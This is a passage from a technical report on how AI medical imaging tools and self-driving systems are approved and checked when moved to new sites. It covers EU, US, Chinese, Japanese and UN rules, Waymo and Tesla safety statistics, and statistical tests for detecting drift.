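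A notified body reviews the provider's evidence but does not normally visit the hospitals that will use the tool. Its certificate for products such as medical devices can last up to five years, and the provider can apply to extend it. A hospital may replace its scanners while the certificate is still valid.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The requirements on data, accuracy and instructions do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to the dates in the table, because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities to run the system.

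The regulation also removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's requirements apply directly. The Commission must now add matching requirements to the separate machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A company that moves a warehouse robot to a new kind of floor will eventually find its duties in the machinery regulation. Vehicles also have their own approval system.

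The July 2026 amendment left medical devices under the AI Act, but a broader revision of the medical device regulations, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would treat them as the amendment treats machinery. If the proposal becomes law, the rules on geographical setting will apply to medical software only through device law. Even if it doesn't, the Commission can exempt products from individual AI Act requirements where the products' own law already gives equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements, so the provider of an AI system that reads medical scans can't yet be sure that Article 10(4) will apply in full.

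If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a system before the relevant date, later copies of the same model are exempt from the new requirements as long as the design does not change significantly. Suppose a company first sells a scan reader in Spain in March 2028. A private clinic in Finland could buy the same model in 2031 for use with a scanner on which nobody had tested it, and the AI Act would require no assessment. Medical device law would still apply. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, but the article does not specify whether public hospitals count.

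Under the exemption, a company that knows its model works poorly on the Finnish scanner can avoid the work of complying with the whole Act by leaving the model unchanged. Retraining the model to work better on that scanner would probably be a significant change, and the whole Act would then apply to it.

### When a change requires a new assessment

Under Article 43(4), a provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

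The definition refers to a change in the AI system. A new hospital, a different mix of patients or a new scanner is a change in the system's surroundings, so none of them triggers a new assessment on its own. The rule therefore largely excludes the distribution shifts that cause most of the problems at new sites, unless the provider responds to them by altering the product or its stated purpose.

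Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are explicitly not substantial modifications if the provider set them out in the original technical documentation. For other systems, the definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes foreseen in the first assessment. The instructions for users must describe any such planned changes.

After a poor local test, a hospital might change the product's threshold or fine-tune the model. If the provider had stated in advance that sites may set the threshold anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8, and explained how to choose it, a hospital that moved from 0.6 to 0.5 would still be using the product as assessed. Local fine-tuning is riskier. A hospital that retrained the model on its own patients, without a plan from the provider, could be making a substantial modification. The Act would then treat the hospital as the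 provider, with all the duties that involves.

### The missing standard on accuracy

"Appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data need more exact definitions before anyone can check them. The EU leaves much of this work to harmonised standards, which its standards bodies draft at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows a standard the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. The Commission asked for detailed technical specifications for each of the main requirements, and its *General FAQ* lists accuracy and robustness separately.

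Work on the standards is well behind schedule. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible, missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. In October 2025, they agreed on exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts (CEN and CENELEC, 2025).

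By October 2026, European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for the EU AI Act, EN 18286, on quality management. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). Quality management covers the procedures a provider must have, including those for testing, but it does not specify how many hospitals or scanners a test must include.

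The standards on accuracy and robustness are still at an early stage. Robustness was part of a draft numbered 18229-2, but the standards bodies have since reorganized the series and given that number to transparency. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for a separate part on accuracy, and DIN lists the same date for robustness. The first duties apply 16 months after that date.

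The accuracy standard will contain terminology, requirements and guidance for organizations that sell AI systems or put them into service, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The standard is not specific to any sector, so it could cover how a provider should choose and report a metric, but it is unlikely to specify what sensitivity a mammography tool needs or whether results from one make of machine are enough.

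A related draft on computer vision is further along. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines several dozen metrics, from F1 to measures of calibration, and sets requirements for calculating them. It calls for evaluators to explain how they match predicted boxes to true ones before they calculate F1. This matters because the matching rule can change the score. The German-trained car detector scored low in America largely because the rule on overlap was strict. But the draft describes its metrics as measurements at one point in time, under defined test conditions, which "do not, on their own, guarantee stable performance across all deployment contexts". A provider could therefore follow the standard exactly and still have no evidence about performance on scanner C.

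*Lost in Vagueness*, a 2025 critique, doubts that general standards can fill this gap. It points out that the planned extension of the international series on robustness deals only with neural networks, and argues that one more document is unlikely to cover the risks of very different uses. Providers would have to interpret the requirements themselves and might do so arbitrarily. The Commission's request does allow for sector-specific standards where appropriate. A standard for imaging software could name the scanner settings to vary in a test, which a standard for all AI can't do.

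There is also a dispute over who writes the standards. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, pressed the Commission to be more open about how they are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The details of the standards matter to hospitals because a standard, rather than the law, may settle questions such as whether to report results for each make of scanner.

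### Clearance in the United States

Most AI imaging tools in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer compares the new device with one already on sale, called the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the differences raise no new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

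For an AI tool, the FDA usually asks for test results as well. But clearance legally depends on how the product compares with another product, the predicate, which may itself have been tested narrowly. When the FDA clears a tool, it has found the evidence adequate for the stated use, but the tool and its predicate may never have run on a particular hospital's make of scanner.

The FDA accepts data from foreign clinical investigations if they follow good clinical practice, a set of rules that protect participants and the reliability of the data. If a manufacturer of a high-risk device seeks full approval on foreign data alone, those data must also apply to the US population and to US medical practice. A manufacturer with German data, for example, has to argue that its patients resemble American ones in the ways that matter for the device. For AI software, the argument should also cover scanners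 and imaging protocols, because images may differ even when patients are similar.

After clearance, a manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The manufacturer decides whether a change meets either condition and records its reasons. A developer that wanted to retrain its model every few months could have to make many submissions.

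In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve changes to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both. The plan describes the intended changes, how each will be developed and tested, and the likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. FDA guidance from December 2024 treats new sources of the same type of input as suitable for a plan, and another make of scanner would be an example.

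A useful plan for the scan reader might commit the provider to collecting at least 280 true cases on each new make of scanner, from hospitals that supplied no training data, and to adding the scanner only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was above 85%. A plan that promised only to "verify acceptable performance" would leave the provider just as free to add scanners but would reassure the hospital much less.

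In January 2025 the FDA also published draft guidance on AI devices, covering them from design to monitoring after sale. It recommends test data that represent the intended patients and equipment, and it encourages manufacturers to summarize a model's development and performance in a short "model card". The agency marked the document as not for implementation. Even final FDA guidance of this kind does not legally bind manufacturers, so a hospital that wants a model card should ask for one in the contract.

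### Local data in China and Japan

China's guidance places more emphasis on where the evidence comes from. Under a 2018 guideline on foreign trial data, manufacturers should consider differences in patients and in the conditions of medical care. Review guidance from 2019 on deep-learning software also calls for clinical trials at hospitals other than those that supplied most of the training data, spread over as wide an area as possible. Such trials directly check for the shortcuts that chest X-ray networks learned from particular hospitals. However, a trial spread across Chinese regions gives little evidence of how the software would perform at a hospital in Brazil.

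Japan can accept foreign evidence if the manufacturer shows that it applies to Japanese patients and practice. The Siemens lung nodule tool got Japanese approval although none of the institutions named in its package insert was Japanese. Since 2020, Japan has had its own procedure for agreeing in advance on later changes to a product.

### One tool on an unlisted scanner

The table covers the scan reader's move to the hospital with scanner C. In the EU column, we assume that the AI Act's requirements already apply and that no exemption for older products applies.

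| Event | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital runs the unchanged tool on C, which the instructions do not list | No new assessment, but the hospital departs from the instructions | No new clearance; doctors may use a device outside its labelling, but the manufacturer may not promote that use |
| The provider adds C to the instructions and leaves the software alone | New assessment if this alters the intended purpose and the first assessment did not foresee it | New 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
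| The provider retrains the tool for C under a plan agreed in advance | No new assessment | No new 510(k) |
| The provider retrains the tool for C without such a plan | New assessment if this affects compliance or the intended purpose | New 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |

Until August 2028, only EU medical device law governs this case. It requires that if a manufacturer intends a device for use with other equipment, the whole combination must be safe and must not impair the device's stated performance. The instructions must mention any restrictions. A provider that sells the reader for use with scanner C is therefore responsible for how the two work together. But the law sets no numerical limit on how much worse a tool may perform on one machine than on another.

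The case is harder when the instructions list no scanners. The hospital connects scanner C, the software accepts the images, and none of the events in the table occurs. Something similar happened in the Swiss mammography programme, where the product was licensed for every machine in use, including the Philips machines on which it performed much worse.

A hospital can ask the provider to confirm in writing that C is within the intended purpose, and to send the test results for C. If the provider agrees, its sales statement helps to define the intended purpose, and it has to be able to support the claim. If it declines, the hospital learns that the provider is unwilling to confirm or document this use, which the approval did not reveal.

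### Whether one approval should cover so much

Critics can fairly object that a single approval, based on evidence from a few hospitals, allows a product to be used in thousands. Buyers read the CE mark or an FDA clearance as a sign that the product works, but Youssef and colleagues argue that even a good external validation can't show that a model is safe at a particular hospital. Patients at small hospitals are most at risk because those hospitals are the least able to run their own tests.

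The usual objection to testing every setting is that it would keep useful products off the market, and the sample sizes required support this objection. At 139 cancers per test, a provider that tested three makes of mammography machine in each of the EU's 27 countries would need 11,259 cancers. At the cancer rate in the Swiss study, that means nearly two million mammograms, about seven times as many as in the large study of Mia. Most small companies could not do this, and a new software version might make the results obsolete before testing was complete.

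Waiting for local evidence can also harm patients. In 2021, WHO recommended tuberculosis software without waiting for a trial in every country, and told each programme to calibrate the threshold locally. Requiring full local evidence first would probably have left many programmes without the software, including some with too few people to read X-rays.

But the reply is much weaker for equipment than for places, because there are thousands of hospitals and only a handful of common makes of scanner. Testing one product on three makes, with 139 cancers on each, would take about 73,000 mammograms at the Swiss rate, and stored images could supply many of them. The 2026 amendment also extends the option of real-world testing before approval to products such as medical devices, with safeguards for the people involved. It would be reasonable to expect a provider to test its product on each make of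 machine it sells for, and to leave the differences between hospitals to local tests.

Providers should also disclose which machines they tested their tools on, since this would cost almost nothing. If the hospital had read in the instructions that nobody had tested the tool on scanner C, it would have known to run the tool silently first.

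## Taking driving systems to new cities and countries

A city that admits a driving system has to judge it on much rarer events than a hospital judging a scan reader does. One in every 50 scans checked by the hypothetical scan reader is a true case, while human drivers in the American areas where Waymo has published results have a crash with serious injuries about once every five million miles. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Tesla sells software that steers and brakes while a human driver supervises, and it has spent much of 2026 seeking permission to offer it across the EU.

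### How Waymo enters a city

Waymo builds a single driving system for all cities and then looks for what is different about each one. Waymo (2022) described testing in 13 US states so that the software would generalize, which lets engineers concentrate on local climates and road rules. According to Waymo (2023), specialists first drive a small fleet by hand in a new city. The cars then drive themselves while specialists on board report anything unusual, and engineers run the software in a virtual replica of the city.

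The company has since said that its engineers compare the system's driving in the new city with its record elsewhere and look for local features that explain any difference. They then refine the software and validate it before the service opens. Some local differences are easy to fix once someone notices them, such as American cars being larger than the German cars used to train the lidar detector. But a small test fleet can only reveal the differences it encounters, and it may not encounter rare events such as floods in a few months of driving.

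### Crash rates in five areas

Waymo publishes crash rates for five areas, based on 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. The table shows crashes per million miles, regardless of fault. An airbag crash is one in which an airbag opened in any vehicle involved.

| Area | Million miles | Injury crashes: Waymo | Injury crashes: humans | Airbag crashes: Waymo | Airbag crashes: humans |
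|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.30 | 1.32 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.32 | 1.93 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.24 | 2.32 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0.23 | 2.77 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.29 | 1.61 |

Overall, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes of each kind than the human benchmark. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, but most of that variation comes from differences in the human benchmark. In Atlanta, for example, the reduction was 87%, though Waymo's own injury crash rate was almost the same as in Los Angeles. Judging whether the system drives as well in a new city as in the old ones therefore requires Waymo's own rates as well as the percentages.

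The human figures come from police reports and mileage statistics for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. Waymo also adjusts them for where in each county its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their county average is then 1.6. For a taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown, the right benchmark is 3.1. A fleet with 1.6 injury crashes per million miles would therefore match the county average but have about half the crash rate of human drivers under the adjusted benchmark.

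Because of this adjustment, the benchmark changes when the cars start driving in different areas. In Waymo's figures up to the end of 2025, the human injury rate for San Francisco was 7.47. Six months later it was 6.71, probably in part because the cars had spread to quieter parts of the Bay Area.

A second adjustment accounts for unreported crashes. The US government estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by almost half. Without this correction, the overall benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The airbag figures are not corrected this way, and they show the same 82% reduction.

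Anyone who calculates a benchmark independently also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. The average American crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles, so the national rate in 2022 was 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a company's rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make the company look almost twice as bad as it is.

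Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages that don't show when people drive.

### What no serious crashes in Atlanta can prove

By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a crash that caused serious or fatal injuries. Waymo (2026) estimates that human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over that distance. But if Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they would have had a 30% chance of having none (e to the power of −1.2). By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could have been as high as three crashes in that distance, or two and a half times the human rate.

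Three months later, the cars had driven 8.6 million miles, and the number of serious crashes expected at the human rate had risen to 1.9. The cars had still had none, which Waymo's website lists as a 100% reduction. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of the same result. Waymo's cars would have to drive about 14 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash before the rule of three put their rate below the human one.

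Milder crashes happen more often, so their rates can be compared after fewer miles. At the benchmark rates, the same 8.6 million miles would have produced 24 airbag crashes and 56 injury crashes. Waymo had about two and seven, respectively, and differences that large can't plausibly be due to chance.

Evidence about Waymo's risk of serious crashes in Atlanta comes mainly from the other four areas. Across all five areas, Waymo had about three serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58. This record applies to Atlanta only if the city resembles the other areas. Atlanta's rate of crashes that deploy airbags is close to theirs, which is some evidence that it does.

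The published areas may not be typical, though. Waymo has driven in more than ten major cities, but at the end of 2025 it left Atlanta out of its published results, explaining that the mileage was too low for statistically significant results. A minimum mileage is a fair condition for publication, but if Waymo waited for significance, a city where it did no better than human drivers might never qualify. Waymo says it makes each comparison when earlier calculations indicate that there are enough miles to detect a difference, which is closer to a minimum-mileage rule. Outsiders can find a missing city's crash reports in federal data, but they can't calculate a crash rate until Waymo releases the mileage.

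### Independent checks on the benchmarks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, used a different method. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of 977 incidents involving self-driving vehicles between 2021 and 2024. They excluded about a quarter, such as those on private property, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the rest to the police. They judged that only 22% would have been reported. This method avoids estimating how many crashes involving human drivers go unreported, but it depends on the researchers' judgement.

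Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same areas and years. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven few miles there. For injury crashes alone, the overall rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

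The weak result in San Francisco is hard to interpret. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that it may reflect inconsistency about which crashes belong in police records. The comparison area may also have mattered, because Teoh and colleagues used human crash rates for the whole urban area and did not adjust for where Waymo's cars drove. If the cars spent more time than human drivers in the densest parts, the comparison was unfair to Waymo.

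Other limits of the data favour Waymo. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that the IIHS study covers no freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and that robotaxis often drive empty, so a collision has fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as crashes that caused an injury. That is a good answer to the point about empty cars, but the freeway gap remains, because Waymo now drives on some freeways but says it has too few miles there for a comparison. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars in the dataset drove only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped beforehand, so the results are weak evidence of how the cars would do in an unmapped town.

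Streetsblog USA also calls the human driver a "way too low" bar. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo has compared its system with a model of an alert, sober driver in simulations, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. An insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re came closer to a demanding comparison by looking at human drivers of cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which tend to have better safety features than older cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers.

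### School buses, a utility pole and floods

Crash rates can miss a local failure. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, a rule that most European countries don't have. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because its software could drive past such buses. This kind of recall is a software update, so the cars can stay on the road. Austin's school district had recorded 19 cases that school year, some after Waymo had already changed the software. A car that passes a bus illegally without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash rate, so Austin could have one of Waymo's best safety records despite this problem.

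An earlier recall followed a 2024 crash in Phoenix, where a driverless car hit a utility pole in an alley. The poles there stood level with the road, with no kerb around them. Waymo changed how the software responds to such poles and added the edge of the roadway to its map. Engineers could have driven millions of miles on streets with kerbs without discovering the fault.

A company can stop driving in conditions its software can't yet handle. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Waymo had suspended its service in Atlanta because its cars couldn't handle flooding. Stopping protects passengers, but only if the company or the car detects the condition in time. It also removes the most difficult hours from the crash statistics.

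### New sensors and snow

Waymo is also changing its hardware. It says its sixth-generation system has fewer than half as many cameras as the fifth, and that the new cameras have 17-megapixel sensors. The lidar and radar are also new. Waymo plans to fit the system to different vehicles, including the Ojai and the Hyundai IONIQ 5. Each change is an acquisition shift, and different vehicles also brake and steer differently.

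The published crash rates combine all hardware versions, because splitting the miles would make each result less precise. The rates may therefore reflect the old sensors more than the new ones. Comparing them with human crash rates is also a poor way to detect a decline. If the new hardware doubled the rate of airbag crashes from 0.29 to 0.58 per million miles, Waymo's rate would still be 64% below the human benchmark.

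Comparing the new hardware with the old is more sensitive, but requires many miles of driving. At the old rate, ten million miles would produce about three airbag crashes, with a 3% chance of seven or more. If seven crashes were the threshold for an alarm, a doubled rate would reach it only 36% of the time. Waymo's fleet drives over four million miles a week, so it could collect more data quickly once the new hardware was widespread. Waymo (2026) announced in October that a new version of the Ojai would soon carry passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas. San Francisco and Los Angeles are good places to measure the effect of a change in vehicle, because the older cars have a long record on the same streets.

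Performance in snow is harder to judge because none of the five areas gets much of it, so neither the Waymo nor the human figures cover it. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* sets out four steps: understand the conditions, design a solution that works in many places, validate it and expand gradually. The cars distinguish snow, slush and ice, slow down when they detect less grip, and share what they find with the rest of the local fleet. Waymo tests them on winter roads, on closed courses where it can make them lose traction, and in simulation.

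When it published that account, the company had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snowy places. At the average rate for the five areas, human drivers would have about 0.2 injury crashes in 50,000 miles, and only about one even if snow made crashes five times as common. Until the service has run through some winters, evidence that the system is safe in snow therefore has to come from the closed courses and simulations. A fair benchmark will also need human mileage in snow, which annual averages don't provide.

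### Tesla's supervised system in the Netherlands

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the company has since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving. Despite the original name, the driver remains responsible and must watch the road. RDW used an EU procedure for new technology that existing rules don't cover. The approval was valid only in the Netherlands at first, but other member states can recognize it before all member states vote on it.

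Tesla has far more experience with the system in the United States, but RDW says the American and European versions are not comparable because their software and functions differ. An American crash rate therefore describes a different version, however many miles it covers. American failures don't automatically count against the European version either, though they are a good reason to test it for the same faults. The legal systems also differ, since European authorities approve a vehicle before sale, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards.

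RDW describes its evidence in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It compared data from 1.8 million km of driving with the system in Europe against data from recent Teslas without it. RDW checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed its statistics. It also carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own, on test tracks and public roads, over more than 3,000 hours.

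RDW did not publish the results, because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during approval. In April it announced that the system was safer than other driver assistance systems, but in its June explanation it called the system "at least as safe". Neither statement compares the system with a person driving unaided. 1.8 million km is also too short to judge safety from crashes, since even at the human rate on Waymo's American streets, there would be only about two airbag crashes. Approval must therefore have depended on other evidence, such as how the system behaved in tests and how well it kept drivers attentive.

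By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". By the rule of three, that is consistent with up to 125 such incidents per billion km. About five people die on Dutch roads for every billion km that motor vehicles travel, which works out to an average of 0.12 deaths per 24 million km. A system with the same death rate would have an 89% chance of causing no deaths over that distance. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than normal, the system would need to drive about 600 million km without a death, or 25 times as far.

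RDW's explanation does not define a relevant incident. If the term includes every crash with an injury, the record is more informative, because injuries are much more common than deaths. But the record covers the system and an attentive driver together, and each car had driven only about 600 km on average. IIHS warns that supervising such systems is monotonous and that many drivers come to trust them too much, so the first weeks may be safer than later months. RDW has for now required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, which should reveal any such decline in safety sooner.

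### Speed limits and the EU vote

Other countries objected mainly to a function that let drivers set a margin by which the car could exceed the speed limit, and crash data could not settle that objection. In a letter of 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration asked EU countries to reject the system unless Tesla removed the function, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). The agency argued that routine speeding by automated systems could undermine the law and the expected safety benefits. Danish and Estonian officials replied that the driver is responsible for the car's speed.

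The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group in Brussels, has also drawn attention to speeding. Its *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, includes a picture of the system exceeding a speed limit.

Tesla originally allowed a margin of 50% over the speed limit, so a car could travel at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved a cut to 10% in November. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so compared with 50 km/h, it is more than twice as long at 75 km/h and 21% longer at 55 km/h. The change very probably makes the system safer, but it only partly meets Sweden's objection, since the car can still break the limit. The 24 million km were also driven with an earlier version of the system.

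Nearly a dozen countries have followed the Dutch approval. Italy is the largest to have begun a rollout, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Finland, which had earlier raised concerns, approved the system in November, according to Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla Assisted Driving cars ahead of EU vote* (2026). These recognitions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because a country that accepts the Dutch findings without doing its own tests adds no new data. RDW's explanation doesn't break down the 1.8 million km by country, so a Finnish official can't tell from it how much of the driving was on roads like Finland's.

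EU countries could vote on whether to approve Tesla's assisted driving technology on 15 December 2026, after two meetings without a vote and a postponement from 1 December. Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. France had said it would oppose the original version and later announced its own tests, but on 4 December it said it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). It has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads and a quick response to drivers' feedback. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before EU-wide approval.

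A rejection would also end the national approvals. The Danish road authority says the Dutch approval would lapse after six months. If the vote succeeds, every member state will have to accept the system, including any that voted against it.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for systems that do all the driving. They would apply to cars like Waymo's. Tesla's supervised system falls outside them because a human driver remains in charge.

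The manufacturer must first define the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive. It must then produce a safety case, which uses documented evidence to argue that the system can drive safely in those conditions. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), which summarizes one of the two new texts, the evidence must come from simulation, track tests and real roads. If a system is approved for dry city streets, the manufacturer needs new evidence before it can add snow to the domain. The manufacturer chooses the conditions and has to support that choice, as with the intended purpose in the EU's AI Act.

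The rules also require an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, which is how it finds and controls risks throughout the system's life. The system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. This is stricter than matching the average driver in Waymo's benchmarks, so an 82% reduction in crashes doesn't by itself show that Waymo meets the standard.

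Once vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must continuously monitor their performance and report on it, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data. This reporting matters most when the vehicles start operating in a new place. The school bus failures in Austin became known because the buses had cameras and the district complained, but a regulator can't expect every town to have cameras on its buses and report problems.

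The effect of one country's approval in another depends on which of two international agreements applies. Europe, Japan and many other countries belong to a 1958 agreement under which a country that applies a UN regulation accepts approvals granted by the others. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities also covered authorities that receive an approval. The United Kingdom answered that they covered only those that grant one. A small country can therefore accept a driverless car without the expertise to assess it, but it depends heavily on the skill of the authority that granted the approval. National traffic laws and permits for taxi services still apply.

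The United States, Canada and China use a parallel text, called a global technical regulation, which each country turns into its own law. It doesn't oblige them to accept each other's approvals. China has said that its national rules build on the draft and add more detailed requirements, so a manufacturer with European approval may still need new tests in China.

UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption. But the 1958 agreement normally gives countries six months to object to a new regulation, so the first approvals under the rules may not come before 2027.

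### Safety cases or fixed tests

The UN rules rely mainly on the safety case, whereas many traditional vehicle rules set a fixed test that a car either passes or fails. Anyone with a test track can repeat a fixed test, two manufacturers' results are comparable, and the public can understand what a pass means. A safety case may run to thousands of pages, much of it confidential. The manufacturer chooses the claims and often the measurements, and two competent authorities could reach different conclusions from the same safety case.

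No fixed list of tests can cover everything a car will meet in a new city. A list written in Geneva might well have left out American school buses, and few people would have thought to include a Phoenix alley with poles at road level. Developers can also tune a system to known tests. A safety case can require the company to explain how it looked for local hazards and how the car will respond to unforeseen ones.

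Passing a test a few times is also weak evidence of a low failure rate. A car would have to stop correctly for 300 buses in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than 1% of the time. At a 1% failure rate, a fleet that met 2,000 stopped buses in a school year could illegally pass 20 of them, about as many as in Austin. It is easy to do 300 runs in simulation, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulated bus is, which is why the UN rules set credibility requirements for virtual tests.

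A safety case is better for judging overall risk, which depends on rare combinations of events, while fixed tests are better for local rules with a clear right answer, such as stopping for a school bus or obeying a speed limit. The dispute over Tesla's speed margin might have been shorter if the EU had decided beforehand whether an assisted car may exceed the limit at all. A country or city that accepts someone else's safety case could still write a short list of fixed tests for its own roads and ask the company for the results before the first cars arrive.

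## Detecting degradation in use

A system that passes every test before launch can still get worse afterwards because of drift, a distribution shift that develops over time at one site. To notice a decline, someone has to decide what to measure each week and how large a change should raise an alarm.

Suppose the invented scan reader, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, runs at a hospital that scans 100 people a week, of whom an average of two have the disease (2% prevalence). The hospital has the scans and the tool's scores immediately, but some diagnoses take two years. An alarm based only on scans and scores can therefore go off sooner than one based on diagnoses, but it is much weaker evidence that the tool has got worse.

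### Alarms that need no labels

The simplest thing to track is the share of people the tool flags, which should be about 6.7%. If it rose to 12%, the hospital would need about 170 scans, less than two weeks' worth, to have an 80% chance of noticing with a one-sided test at the 5% level. But if sensitivity fell to 80% and nothing else changed, the share would drop only to 6.5%, and noticing that would take about 96,000 scans, or 18 years.

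The flag rate ignores most of the information in the scores. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two whole sets of scores, one from a period when the tool worked well and one from recent weeks. For every possible score s, F(s) is the share of scores at or below s, and the statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over s of |F_old(s) − F_new(s)|

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares old scores with new ones using D, the largest gap between the share of old scores and the share of new scores at or below the same value. If nothing has changed, D exceeds 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) only about 5% of the time, where n is the number of old scores and m is the number of new ones. For 2,000 old scores and 200 new ones, this limit is 0.10. If half the old scores but only 38% of the new ones are below 0.2, D is at least 0.12 and the test raises an alarm.

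This test handles one number at a time, but an image, or the neural network's internal description of it, consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares them all together. It works like the test of whether two hosts serve the same language model, with old and new data in place of the two sets of answers. It adds the average similarity within the old data to the average similarity within the new data, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets.

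A common measure of the similarity between two images is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between their descriptions. It is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. The scale σ is often the median distance in the old data. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) compared 200 old and 200 new chest X-rays and used the same shuffling method, with 999 shuffles, to judge the result. If b of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,000.

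A third method is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. The hospital marks old scans 0 and new ones 1, trains on half of each and tests on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess. On 200 test scans, half of them old, guessing would get 113 or more right less than 5% of the time, so a score that high is evidence of a shift. Staff can also look at the scans the classifier most confidently identifies as new to help explain the alarm. But a powerful classifier may learn to recognize something trivial, such as a changed label in the corner of the image.

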